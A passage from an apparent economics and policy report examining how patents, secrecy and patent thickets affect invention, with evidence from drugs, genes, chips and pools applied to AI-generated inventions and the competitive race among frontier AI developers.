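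The patent race formula predicts that halving the prize roughly halves each firm's effort, while halving the years of protection seems to reduce investment in new drug uses by much less than half. A shorter right for AI-generated inventions could therefore reduce the reward for racing while still supporting most of the testing. This is a large extrapolation, because the drug companies were mostly deciding whether to run a trial on their own product, with no rival to beat.

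The start date of a short exclusive right matters more than its length. Patent terms run from filing, so a five-year patent on a molecule that needs eight years of trials would be worthless because it would expire before anyone could sell the drug. American drug law avoids this problem by also giving new chemical compounds five years of market exclusivity, starting at approval. Regulators grant this exclusivity based on their own assessment of the product, which does not consider who or what conceived the compound. A company that lost its patent on an AI-generated drug because it had no human inventor could therefore still keep generics out for a few years. Denying patents would reduce the reward for AI-generated drugs in the United States but not eliminate it.

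National reforms may also do less than reformers hope. Budish and colleagues note that two earlier studies of changes in national patent law found no effect on innovation, probably because one country's law has little effect on worldwide returns. A change in a small country's law would hardly alter what a frontier AI developer can earn. The United States is an exception because it is such a large market for drugs.

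### The Bayh-Dole figures

De Rassenfosse and colleagues base part of their case for commercialisation on how rarely companies licensed government-held patents before the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. Critics of the licensing figures, including the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, have pointed out that many of these patents arose from Defense Department contracts under which the contractor could have kept ownership but chose not to. The companies that knew the inventions best had already turned down exclusive rights to them. The low licensing rate is therefore weak evidence of what happens when exclusivity is unavailable, and may only show that the government held patents its contractors had not wanted.

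The rise in university patenting after 1980 is also weak evidence of the Bayh-Dole Act's effect. *The Growth of Patenting and Licensing by U.S. Universities* (Mowery, Nelson and colleagues, 2001) examined Columbia, Stanford and the University of California and concluded that the Act was only one of several causes. Biomedical research was growing, and universities had started to patent more before the law changed. Licensing income is also a poor measure of use, because a university that begins to charge for something it used to give away will earn more even if use does not increase.

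The case for exclusivity in commercialisation therefore rests mainly on the drug evidence, which is much stronger but narrower. It covers products that are expensive to test and cheap to copy, and many AI-generated inventions will not fit that description.

### Celera and the race for the genome

The most detailed study of how exclusive rights affect later work starts with the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In May 1998 a new company, Celera, said it would sequence the genome in three years. The public project then moved its finishing date up to 2003 and announced that it would release a rough draft before then, though it had previously aimed for a near-perfect sequence. Both sides published drafts in February 2001.

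Many observers attribute the public project's acceleration to Celera. If they are right, this is a rare real example of an incumbent behaving as the race models predict, by hurrying and temporarily accepting lower quality when a rival with a prospect of exclusive rights appeared. The public scientists wanted to get genes into the public domain before anyone could own them, so the threat of exclusivity sped up even a competitor that sought none for itself. The rough draft harmed nobody, and the project finished the full sequence in 2003, but a developer that releases an unsafe AI system may not be able to repair the damage later.

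Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied what happened to the genes afterwards. Celera had sequenced 1,682 genes, out of about 28,000, that the public project had not yet reached. Its contracts let anyone view the data after agreeing not to commercialise or redistribute it. Academics could use it for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on it. These restrictions ended for each gene when the public project resequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

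Williams made three comparisons:

1. Celera's genes against other genes first read in 2001. By 2009 Celera's had an average of 1.2 scientific papers each, against 2.1, and 3% of them featured in a diagnostic test, against 5.4%. Some of this gap existed for another reason, because the public project had gone first for genes it already knew to be medically important.
2. Each gene against itself, before and after it became free. This removes fixed differences between genes. Papers rose as soon as the restriction ended and stayed higher.
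3. The 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 against the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier research on the genes did not predict which group they fell into, so this is the cleanest comparison.

Celera's rights cut later research and product development by an estimated 20% to 30%. In the third comparison, new papers on the two groups of genes soon appeared at similar rates, but scientists still knew less about the group released a year later when the data ended. The results are consistent with a year of restriction causing the loss of a year of research that nobody later makes up.

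Williams cautions that society may have gained overall, even though 1,682 genes fared worse, if the hope of selling its data drew Celera in and its arrival sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. Paying Celera a lump sum to release its gene data would have kept that benefit and avoided the setback for those genes.

### Why gene patents did less harm

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that gene patents had on average no quantitatively important effect on later innovation. They matched the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications with later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than unpatented ones even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would mislead. They dealt with this in two ways, one of which uses the fact that some patent examiners are stricter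 than others.

The most likely reason for the difference is the kind of right involved. Celera controlled access to its data, so companies had to sign its terms to use the data, and nobody could share what they received. A patent makes the sequence public and restricts only what people do with it, and a laboratory that ignores the patent is at risk only if the owner notices and decides to sue. Rejected applications were generally public as well, so Sampat and Williams were comparing two groups of openly available genes, whereas Williams was comparing data behind a contract with data on an open website.

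Evidence from laboratory mice complicates this account. Williams cites a study by Murray and colleagues of genetically engineered mice to which DuPont held rights. After the restrictions ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20% to 40% compared with papers on unaffected mice. Researchers needed the animals for their experiments, so here too the owner could control access.

An AI developer without patents could release its system's discoveries only to customers who accept its terms, much as Celera did. If Celera is a guide, such contracts hold back later work more than patents do. A rule meant to make discoveries free to use could therefore slow their spread if it pushes developers from patents to contracts.

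### Patents that courts struck down

In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) looked beyond genes to many fields, using cases from the appeals court that hears American patent disputes. A computer randomly assigns the court's judges to panels of three, and some judges strike down patents more readily than others. Whether a patent survived therefore depended partly on luck, so the economists could compare patents that drew sceptical judges with patents that drew lenient ones. They measured later work by citations, since new applicants have to cite relevant earlier patents even after a court has invalidated them.

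Losing a patent in court raised later citations to it by about 50% on average. The increase began only after two years, which fits new inventors entering the field better than it fits publicity from the court case. Almost all of the increase was in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (a group that includes biotechnology), not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It occurred only when large firms had owned the patents, and the extra inventions came from small firms.

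The pattern suggests that patents block later work where licensing talks fail. Galasso and Schankerman's model shows why talks might fail. Suppose a follow-on invention costs 8 to develop and is equally likely to be worth 10 or 14, but only its potential developers know which. If the earlier technology is patented, the patent owner has to set a licence fee without knowing the invention's value. The owner does best by charging 6, which the developers will pay only if the invention is worth 14, so it is developed half the time. Without the patent, it would be developed about 81% of the time.

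A patent on the earlier technology can also help in this model. Without one, two inventors may both hold back because each fears paying for development and then being beaten to the invention. If the follow-on invention has only a 20% chance of being worth 14, the patent owner prefers to charge a low fee of 2, which everyone can pay. The invention then always happens, compared with about 71% of the time without a patent. A patent owner who licenses only one developer also prevents duplicate work.

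That defence of patents is weaker when AI makes invention cheap. If the follow-on invention costs 4 instead of 8, each inventor can afford to try even when a rival is also trying, so the invention happens without coordination. The patent owner's fee can then only discourage them from trying.

The court evidence is limited because patents that reach an appeal are unusually valuable and because courts strike down patents only after the inventions exist. The estimate therefore includes the benefit of removing a patent but omits any inventions that would not have been made without the prospect of one.

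A 1956 settlement with the US government required the Bell System, the telephone monopoly, to license its thousands of existing patents to anyone without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell's patents with similar ones owned by others and found a lasting increase in later inventions, much of it from young and small companies. The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell still dominated the market and could keep competitors out by other means.

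Bell's case suggests that opening up patents may spread AI capability less than hoped. A frontier developer that had to license its patents would keep its computing power, data, staff and customers. The licences might help a small company use an AI technique in farming or logistics, but they would probably do little to create another frontier developer.

The court cases and the Bell settlement suggest that patents on AI methods would mainly burden small companies. Large developers can threaten to countersue each other or agree to exchange licences, so they would keep racing much as before, but fewer outsiders could join. The next section covers how overlapping patents with many owners add to this problem.

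### What publication is worth after 18 months

During the Second World War, the American patent office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, which stopped their examination and barred the inventors from disclosing them or filing abroad. The government lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) found that affected firms moved their patenting into other technical areas, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. The orders also restricted commercialisation and slowed later inventions that built on the hidden ones.

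The orders took away both the patent and its publication, so the study cannot show how much of the damage came from each. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) better isolates the effect of publication. Before the internet, inventors who wanted to read patents often had to visit a library that held them. When the patent office opened such a library in a new city, local patenting rose compared with similar places, although exclusive rights had not changed.

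*Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) finds that biomedical licensing deals came about ten months sooner on average after the United States began publishing patent applications 18 months after filing. The gain reaches only some patents, since de Rassenfosse and colleagues report that between 12% and 16% of American patents change owners during their lifetimes.

Saving ten months is useful for a drug that will sell for more than a decade. In AI, the 18 months before publication may be longer than the invention's useful life. Suppose a better training method has a 70% chance of being out of date within a year. At that rate, the chance that it is still useful after 18 months is about 16%. For a drug with a 5% yearly chance of being overtaken, the chance is about 93%.

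Even a short head start can be valuable. Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for data they knew would be free within two years. Craig Venter, the company's founder, said they "didn't want to wait for it". In Gan's baseline, an 18-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by nearly four.

Rivals would therefore learn from a patent application on an AI method what a developer was doing a year and a half earlier, and an applicant who files only in the United States can ask the patent office not to publish the application until it grants the patent. Publication this late would seldom help a follower catch up, which weakens the idea that granting patents would make the race more open. It would not help regulators much either. Lawmakers who wanted disclosure in return for protection would have to shorten the delay to weeks, and a developer could then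 keep the method secret instead of applying.

### Applying the evidence to AI output

The table sorts the four kinds of AI output by the chances that an owner can keep an invention secret, obtain a right to it and enforce that right. These three chances come from a model by Budish and colleagues, who did not apply it to AI, so the entries in the table are judgements.

| Kind of output | Can the owner profit while keeping it secret? | Could the owner get and enforce a patent? |
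|---|---|---|
| Drugs and other products that rivals can analyse | No | Yes, if the law accepts the inventor |
| Improvements to AI itself | Yes, inside its own data centres | Often doubtful, and copying is hard to detect |
| Safety techniques | Partly, but then only its own systems are safer | Doubtful for software, more likely for hardware |
| Mathematical results | Rarely | No |

Exclusive rights do the most good and the least harm for drugs. Investment in drugs collapses without them, and Galasso and Schankerman found no sign that drug patents block later inventions. Materials and machines probably fall somewhere in between, since many need factories but few need years of trials.

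A drug example helps to show how different an AI method is. If a drug reaches the market eight years after filing, has a 5% chance each year of being overtaken, and each later year's profit is worth 5% less than the year before, a twenty-year patent gives its owner the equivalent of 3.3 years of monopoly profit at today's value. This ignores the risk that the drug fails. Without a patent or some substitute for it, the owner gets nothing.

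Now suppose a developer has a training method that it can use at once, with a 70% chance each year of being overtaken and a 50% chance of leaking. Secrecy gives 1.17 years of profit, and a patent that was certain to be granted and perfectly enforceable would give 1.40, a gain of less than three months. Secrecy is the better choice if the combined chance of getting and enforcing the patent is below about 83%, and the chance is surely lower than that for a method that rivals would run inside their own data centres. The figures are invented, but patents would add similarly little to the reward for any method that goes out of date quickly.

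Refusing patents on AI-generated inventions could, however, change what developers ask their systems to invent. Budish and colleagues describe work by the economic historian Petra Moser on the nineteenth century, when some countries had no patent laws. Inventors there concentrated on industries in which they could rely on secrecy. When the periodic table made chemicals easier to analyse and copy, chemical inventors turned more to patents. By the same logic, a developer that could not protect AI-generated drugs would have reason to use its systems to invent things it can keep secret, and better AI is the most valuable of these. Denying patents would make the best model less valuable to own, as the race models suggest, but it could also move computing power from medicine to capability research. None of the natural experiments shows which effect would be larger.

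Most of the harm to later work would also fall on AI methods, because each new method builds on recent ones, as in the computer and electronics fields, where patents blocked follow-on inventions. The Celera result shows that a short right can do lasting damage in a fast-moving field. A three-year right over a training method would be short by patent standards but would last longer than the method stays in use. A weaker right for AI improvements would therefore need to be limited in some way other than length, for instance by allowing anyone to use the method for a fee.

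Slower progress in AI capability is not always a loss. Economists count blocked inventions as a loss, and for drugs or medical tests they are. A patent that stops a rival from copying a better training method would slow that rival down. But the evidence suggests that such patents would slow small companies and slow the largest developers least, even though the largest developers' speed matters most for catastrophic risk.

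Safety techniques come closest to the missing market that Budish and colleagues describe. A method for catching deception in a model is most useful when every developer adopts it, but its inventor could seldom tell whether a rival was using it without permission. Exclusive rights would bring in little money and might deter adoption. Publicly funded research on old drugs continued at the same rate after private funders withdrew, which suggests that grants are a better way to pay for such work. The same is true of mathematics, for which the law offers no exclusive rights.

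## What the record shows about patent thickets and concentration

The court rulings and expiry dates that economists have studied mostly affect one patent at a time, but many products use hundreds of patents. A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents with many owners, all of whom must license their patents before anyone can sell the product. Thickets form where inventions build on one another and each firm patents its own contribution. If AI makes inventing easier, thickets could become much denser, and a thicket over AI methods might then slow frontier developers, shut out smaller ones, or both.

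### Why several owners can cost more than one

Shapiro (2001), in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, traces the analysis of this problem to the economist Antoine Cournot, who in 1838 considered a brass maker that had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Brass cost more than it would have if a single monopolist had sold both metals, and the two sellers together earned less than that monopolist would have. The same happens when one product needs patents owned by several companies.

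In this report's own illustration, a product costs nothing to make apart from licence fees. Buyers would take 100 units if the product were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. Each patent owner sets its fee independently.

| Patent owners | Fee each | Price | Units sold | Owners' combined income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 2 | $33 | $67 | 33 | $2,222 |
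| 4 | $20 | $80 | 20 | $1,600 |
| 9 | $10 | $90 | 10 | $900 |

Four owners would together earn the most if each charged $12.50, which would give each of them $625. But an owner who expects the other three to charge $12.50 does best by charging $31.25, which raises that owner's income to $977 and lowers each of the others' by $234. Every owner has the same incentive, so all four end up charging $20 and earning $400. Similarly, each firm in a patent race ignores the harm its speed does to its rivals.

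Shapiro's general result is that the markup, as a share of the price, equals N/ε, where N is the number of owners and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. For a given ε, that is N times the markup a single owner would choose. Total fees in the table rise less than N-fold because buyers become more sensitive to price as it rises.

Companies can avoid this royalty stacking by coordinating. In a cross-licence, two firms let each other use their patents, often for no fee. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents as one package. Shapiro thought private deals could do much less about hold-up, which depends on when a manufacturer learns of a patent. Early on, the manufacturer can often design around the patent cheaply. Once its factory is running, the patent owner can demand almost as much as it would cost to stop and redesign.

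AI developers could also face hold-up, because patent applications are published only after an 18-month delay. A developer might unknowingly train a model with a method that a rival had already applied to patent. Training a large model from scratch often costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to WIPO's *Getting the Innovation Ecosystem Ready for AI* (2024). The threat of hold-up is weaker than when Shapiro wrote, because in 2006 the US Supreme Court, in *eBay v. MercExchange*, ended the practice of almost automatically ordering infringers to stop, and many patent owners can now expect only money.

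The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg argued in 1998 that patents can cause a different problem, which they called the tragedy of the anticommons. So many owners can refuse permission that nobody completes the set of deals, and the invention goes unused. With royalty stacking, the licences are available but make the product too expensive. A package price solves royalty stacking, but it does not help if the owners cannot agree on what each patent is worth or if a researcher cannot find all the owners.

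### Chips and phones

The semiconductor industry provides the best record of how large companies behave in a patent thicket. Chip firms said in surveys that patents were among the least effective ways to profit from research, yet they patented more and more. *The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) examined 95 American chip firms between 1979 and 1995. The industry's patents per million dollars of research spending doubled from about 0.3 in 1982 to about 0.6 in 1992.

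Hall and Ziedonis attribute most of the rise in semiconductor patenting to firms with expensive factories, which had the most to lose from hold-up. In 1982 Congress created the Federal Circuit, which favoured patent owners. Polaroid then won almost $1 billion from Kodak and forced it out of instant photography, and Texas Instruments began to sue other chip makers. Manufacturers responded with defensive patenting, holding patents mainly to deter lawsuits by threatening a countersuit. One firm increased its yearly applications from around 100 in 1993 to over 650 in 1996, while its research budget stayed roughly stable, by patenting inventions it had previously not bothered to patent. Some firms negotiated licences by counting patents because valuing each one was too hard.

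These portfolios let established manufacturers trade rights and keep producing. A new manufacturer had nothing to trade, and one executive estimated that it would have to spend $100–200 million on licences for basic manufacturing principles that "do not transfer any currently useful technologies".

Stronger patents also helped some newcomers to the chip industry. After 1982, more firms entered the industry to design chips and pay others to make them, and patents helped these firms raise venture capital and defend niche products. The evidence on motives comes from interviews at only seven firms, and the statistics leave out large diversified firms such as IBM and Toshiba.

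The smartphone lawsuits of the 2010s followed a similar course at greater expense. Apple, Microsoft and others bought the patents of Nortel, a bankrupt telecoms company, for $4.5 billion in 2011. Google then bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility, which had about 17,000 patents, for $12.5 billion. In 2012 a jury ordered Samsung to pay Apple just over $1 billion, and the two companies settled in 2018 after years of appeals and retrials. Apple and Google dropped their suits against each other in 2014. The leading companies kept selling and improving their phones throughout, and there is little sign that the lawsuits slowed the technology.

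### Do thickets keep newcomers out?

In *Technology Entry in the Presence of Patent Thickets*, Hall, Helmers and von Graevenitz (2015) used data on about 20,000 British firms in 34 areas of technology to test whether thickets discourage entry. They measured thickets by counting triples, groups of three firms in which each holds patents that could block the other two. They looked at when firms first applied for a patent in each area between 2002 and 2009.

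The economists measured technological opportunity and complexity separately because critics say that thickets are just a feature of fast-moving fields, which also attract newcomers. Greater opportunity and greater complexity were each associated with more entry, while denser thickets were associated with less entry by both large and small firms. This is a correlation, and entry here means a first patent, so a firm that entered a market without patenting anything would not count.

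In a study of software products cited by Hall and colleagues, Cockburn and MacGarvie found that about 0.8% fewer firms entered a market when it had 1% more existing patents. If AI products resembled other software, a simple extrapolation suggests that doubling the number of patents would roughly halve entry, though a relationship estimated from small differences may not hold for such a large increase.

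### What patent pools did

Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that the first American patent pool, the Sewing Machine Combination of 1856 to 1877, appears to have discouraged patenting and innovation, particularly among its own members. In theory, a pool should encourage innovation because it removes royalty stacking. They also tracked how many stitches per minute machines could sew, a measure that does not depend on decisions to patent. *Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2011), which also covers innovations by new firms, again suggests that pools may discourage innovation.

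The same economists then examined 20 American industries in which firms formed pools under the New Deal. Written Description's *Lampe Moser on Patent Pools* (2012) reports that patenting fell by 16% after a pool formed. Some of that decline may be harmless, since firms that share patents have less need to file defensive ones, but that would not explain slower improvement in machines.

Governments sometimes encourage patent pools. In 1917 the aircraft industry formed one after the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, Franklin Roosevelt, pressed it to do so for wartime production. But according to Shapiro, competition law more often hinders such pools, because authorities are suspicious when rivals cooperate.

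### Why thickets often matter less than people fear

The anticommons worry began with medical research, where scientists use many patented tools. *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003) reports 70 interviews with people at drug companies, biotechnology firms and universities. Most had been able to continue their work by buying licences, inventing around patents, using public databases, challenging weak patents in court or infringing, often in the belief that research was exempt. Very few could name a worthwhile project that patents had stopped, although genetic tests for patients were an exception. A later review, *Whither the Research Anticommons?*, also concluded that the predicted anticommons had not materialised to a significant extent, which agrees with the finding that gene patents had no important average effect on later research.

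University researchers could ignore patents because the owners rarely saw inside their laboratories and had little to gain from suing. AI developers also work in private, but patent owners could win much more money by suing them.

### What cheap invention changes

All of this happened when the cost of inventing limited how many inventions a firm could make. De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect invention machines to put pressure on patent offices, patent ownership and patent thickets.

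The US patent office received about 650,000 applications in the 2021 financial year. Suppose it can examine that many a year, and AI raises filings by a fifth. The queue then grows by 130,000 a year, and after five years a new applicant waits a year longer. If filings double, the wait grows by a year every year. The delay makes hold-up worse, because other companies cannot tell which pending claims will become enforceable patents.

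In the 1990s, cheaper DNA sequencing led to a surge of patent applications on gene fragments. The patent office estimated that one examiner would need more than 90 years to work through them. It eventually reduced the problem by requiring applicants to explain what the underlying gene did, and the courts upheld that requirement. An office that receives many applications on AI-generated molecules could similarly require evidence that each one is useful.

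Examiners could also use AI, but de Rassenfosse and colleagues doubt that patent offices will have tools as good as those of the most advanced applicants, and they expect the law to keep a human in the process. Sharing work between countries has made little difference so far, as only about 6,000 of those 650,000 applications came through the main work-sharing programme. Applicants with invention machines could search for earlier inventions themselves at little cost, but they have a reason not to search thoroughly.

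Nobody knows how much AI has already increased patenting, because patent records do not show what AI contributed. De Rassenfosse and colleagues recommend a duty to disclose AI's role, partly so that patents involving AI can be counted.

The owners of the best AI models are likely to gain most from cheap filing, because they can find inventions first. To illustrate the scale, WIPO cites GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that found 2.2 million previously unknown crystals, of which about 380,000 are stable. One patent application for each stable material would equal more than half of a year's American filings. Most would be worth little alone, but a large portfolio of them could still be valuable. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Choi and Gerlach in which a bigger portfolio at one firm always reduces a rival's incentive to develop a new product.

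They also expect more patent assertion entities, companies that buy patents and sue over them but make no products. Cross-licences don't protect against these companies because they sell nothing that could infringe. One remedy they suggest is raising application fees as an owner's portfolio grows. A large AI developer could easily afford moderately higher fees, so only a steep increase would deter it.

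### Publishing inventions so that nobody can patent them

Publishing an invention before others apply to patent it keeps it free for everyone, because it is no longer new. Firms have long done this to stop rivals from owning inventions, and some published gene sequences for this reason during the gene-fragment rush. AI that generates inventions could be used to do the same for a whole field. De Rassenfosse and colleagues mention All Prior Art, a project that generates and publishes ideas by computer for this purpose. Google DeepMind published the structures of GNoME's 380,000 stable materials instead of trying to patent each one.

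A publication rules out a patent for lack of novelty only if a skilled person could use it to make the invention. A list of predicted crystals may not meet that standard if nobody knows how to produce them. The list can also leave room for patents on ways of making the crystals or new uses for them. But published ideas also count towards obviousness, so enough of them could make patents hard to get across a whole field.

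Publishing what AI invents could stop a few companies from owning it. Free access is a gain for a material that manufacturers can use at once, but publishing drug molecules could leave them untested, as happened with new uses for drugs that had lost their patent protection.

Mass publication would mostly free inventions for other industries, because frontier developers would still keep their training methods secret. A developer with a better private model could also patent its best inventions before anyone else found and published them.

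### Would a thicket buy time for safety?

If overlapping patents slowed capability research, safety research might have longer to catch up. Nobody has tested this, and several things would have to be true at once. Patent offices would have to grant patents on AI methods, and patent owners would have to detect infringement inside rivals' data centres. The owners would also have to choose to sue rather than make a deal, and the penalties would have to be large enough to change what a very rich company does.

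The table uses the two-firm patent race to give a sense of scale. It keeps the original prize of 10 and assumes that the winner needs a licence to use its invention.

| What the winner owes | Each firm's success rate | Expected wait, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, under a royalty-free cross-licence | 3.37 | 0.15 |
| A tenth of the prize, to an outside patent owner | 3.03 | 0.16 |
| A tenth of the prize, to the losing rival | 2.71 | 0.18 |

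A royalty slows the race more when it goes to the loser, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. Even then, the delay is small compared with the 0.76 periods the firms would take at a jointly chosen pace. Royalties to outsiders would have to take about four-fifths of the prize to slow the firms to that pace.

Large developers would probably cross-license. Each would be likely to infringe some of the others' patents, and each would have expensive models and data centres at risk, much like the chip manufacturers. A royalty-free deal would stop members from excluding each other, so patents on AI methods would add little to the prize and leave their race almost unchanged. The deal is less certain if one developer has an invention machine that is far ahead and owns most of the important patents, since it would gain little from a swap and might refuse. The others would then have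 to pay, design around the patents or challenge them.

AI also makes it easier to design around patents and to challenge them. A system that can invent a training method can often find a different route to the same result, or search old papers for proof that a patent should never have been granted. Shapiro notes that a patent owner cannot charge much when a manufacturer can easily design around the patent. Easier invention therefore adds patents to the thicket but also makes each one easier to avoid. Hold-up would remain a risk for models that a developer has already trained.

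Members of the nineteenth-century sewing-machine patent pool innovated less. If that result carried over to AI, a pool among leading developers might slow them more than a thicket would. A single industry is thin support for a policy, though, and competition authorities might also see a pool of the few largest developers as a cartel.

Smaller companies would have a harder time because a licensing bill of $100–200 million, like the one facing new chip manufacturers, is a small part of a frontier developer's budget but more than most start-ups can raise. Open-weight developers, which release their trained models for anyone to download, would be especially exposed because their models and technical reports are public, which makes infringement easier to find. A per-user royalty is difficult to pay on a free download, and companies that run the model could also be sued. Open-source licences such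 as Apache 2.0 grant permission to use the contributors' patents but offer no protection against outsiders. Linux developers and their corporate users responded to this problem by forming the Open Invention Network, whose members license relevant patents to one another without charge. Open-weight developers could do the same, though the agreement would not bind companies that didn't join.

Because US patents apply only in the United States, a thicket there might also move some research abroad without slowing it. The thicket would include patents on safety techniques too, and if a monitoring method needed licences from six owners, some developers would do without it.

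The most likely result is a patent thicket that slows entrants and open-weight developers but barely slows the leaders. Some race models predict less danger with fewer competitors, so the thicket might still reduce risk, but it would do so by concentrating the industry rather than by slowing the leading developers.

### Patents and capability

A company can own many patents without having a capable model. IBM received more American patents than any other company every year from 1993 to 2021, but it is not a frontier AI developer. A company with enough computing power, data and staff can also lead in capability with few patents, much as the Bell System stayed dominant in telecommunications after it had to license its patents.

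The two kinds of concentration can reinforce each other. The best model may produce the most patentable inventions, and income from those patents can pay for more computing power and staff. The strength of this cycle depends on how much of a developer's income comes from patents and how soon that income arrives.

Patents would affect capability most directly in hardware. A patent owner can buy a rival's chip and take it apart to look for infringement, but cannot inspect a training method that the rival keeps secret. If AI systems begin to design much better chips, whoever owns the patents on them could decide who gets the computing power that every other developer needs. Shared rights to training methods would be of little use to a developer that could not buy the chips.

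## How firms, and AI developers in particular, protect what they invent

A change in patent law can alter the race between AI developers only to the extent that they rely on patents. Since the 1980s, economists have asked research managers in other industries how much they rely on patents. For AI companies, their filings, contracts and lawsuits give a fair idea of how they protect their work.

### What research managers report

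The best-known early study is the Yale survey, in which Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked high-level research executives in more than a hundred manufacturing industries how well different methods protect the advantage from a new product or process. About 650 executives answered on a scale from 1 to 7. For new products, patents averaged 4.3 as a way to prevent copying, while lead time (being first to market) averaged 5.4. For new processes, patents averaged 3.5, behind secrecy at 4.3 and lead time at 5.1.

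*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on the Carnegie Mellon survey, which covered 1,478 American manufacturing research labs in 1994. Each lab estimated the percentage of its recent inventions for which a given method had effectively protected the firm's advantage.

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
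| Manufacturing strength | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Patents came last among these methods in both columns, and did worse for processes, which is the category a training method belongs to.

The Berkeley Patent Survey of 2008, by Stuart Graham, Robert Merges and colleagues, covered 1,332 American technology companies founded since 1998. Software start-ups rated moving first highest among seven ways to profit from their inventions and patents lowest, even though start-ups might need patents more than established firms do because they lack factories and a sales force. Biotechnology start-ups rated patents near the top.

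*Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, from the US government's statistics agency for science (NCSES), gives more recent figures. They are for 2022 and cover companies that spend at least $50,000 on research. "Utility patents" are ordinary patents on inventions.

| Share rating each "very important", 2022 | Trade secrets | Utility patents |
|---|---|---|
| All companies surveyed | 45.5% | 28.1% |
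| Software publishers | 45.0% | 16.2% |
| Data processing and hosting | 47.8% | 25.0% |
| Semiconductors and other components | 48.9% | 31.1% |
| Drugs | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Biotechnology research | 53.1% | 56.3% |

Biotechnology research is one of the few fields in which patents ranked first. Of companies with at least 25,000 employees, 58% rated patents very important, compared with 27% of those with 10 to 19 employees. NCSES dropped these questions from its 2023 survey because it rotates topics between years to reduce the work for smaller companies.

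These figures depend on which firms answer. The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) cites a survey in which only 34% of drug makers rated utility patents very important, probably because it reached more very small firms. Mezzanotti and Simcoe's *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (2025) notes that the government surveys also leave out lead time. Those surveys confirm that secrecy ranks above patents today, but the evidence on lead time is still decades old.

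Mezzanotti and Simcoe analysed earlier years of the government survey, from 2008 to 2015. They found that 1.4% of American firms obtained patents, but those firms did 87% of private research. Among life-science firms, 53% rated patents at least somewhat important, compared with 15% of information technology firms. Firms that value one kind of protection also tend to value the others, and Mezzanotti and Simcoe concluded that companies can't easily swap one for another.

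That correlation counts slightly against the worry, raised several times in the earlier evidence, that developers denied patents would turn to secrecy. But it may only mean that firms with valuable inventions want every protection they can get. For a single invention, a firm still has to choose between a patent and secrecy.

### Why secrecy usually wins, and why drugs are different

Cohen and colleagues also asked the labs why they did not patent particular inventions. Many answered that rivals could easily invent around the patent. Others did not want to disclose the invention or doubted that it was new enough to qualify, and some mentioned the cost. Secrecy avoids these problems while it lasts, and it lasts longest for a process that never leaves the firm's premises. A firm with a head start also gains customers and experience while its rivals catch up.

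Companies that rate patents poorly may still file many of them, as the chip makers did. The National Science Board lists blocking rivals as one of the reasons.

Nearly all of these considerations are reversed in the drug industry. Rivals can analyse a pill, so secrecy does not protect it. Levin and colleagues observed that a molecule is easy to define, which makes a patent on it easier to defend than one on part of a complicated machine. Inventing around the patent is expensive, because a slightly different molecule is a new drug that needs its own trials. Drug makers still rated trade secrets slightly above patents in 2022, perhaps because they also have manufacturing processes and unpublished trial data to protect.

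AI developers sell access to models that customers use without seeing inside them. The developers' most valuable inventions are processes, which go out of date quickly. In the surveys, the firms most like AI developers are software publishers, and only one in six of those rated patents very important.

### Few patents and one pledge

The filings are consistent with this. *IFI Insights* (2026), a report by the patent data firm IFI CLAIMS, counted each company's AI patent applications for 2025.

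| Company | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 2,162 | 682 |
| Google | 1,672 | 671 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 7 |
| xAI | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found |

Google has a large patent portfolio, but it owned many patents long before it built frontier models. The developers that started as AI companies have almost no patents. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has said that "patents are for the weak", according to IFI CLAIMS.

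WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) also gives OpenAI 35 filings, but as its total by late 2025, not for one year. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) had already described two years of applications covering the main uses of ChatGPT. Both counts are tiny. WIPO notes that OpenAI's patents concern product features such as code generation, image generation and text editing, and that the company seems to rely mainly on secrecy and speed. OpenAI may be patenting these features because it could see a rival copying them and prove infringement.

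OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), a statement that first appeared in 2024, pledges to use the patents it does have only defensively. The pledge lapses for anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), by the patent law firm MBHB, objects that these exceptions are very broad. A competitor that takes customers, for example, arguably harms OpenAI. Crouch (2024), a patent law professor, compares the pledge with Tesla's vague offer of its patents in 2014 and suspects it is mostly public relations.

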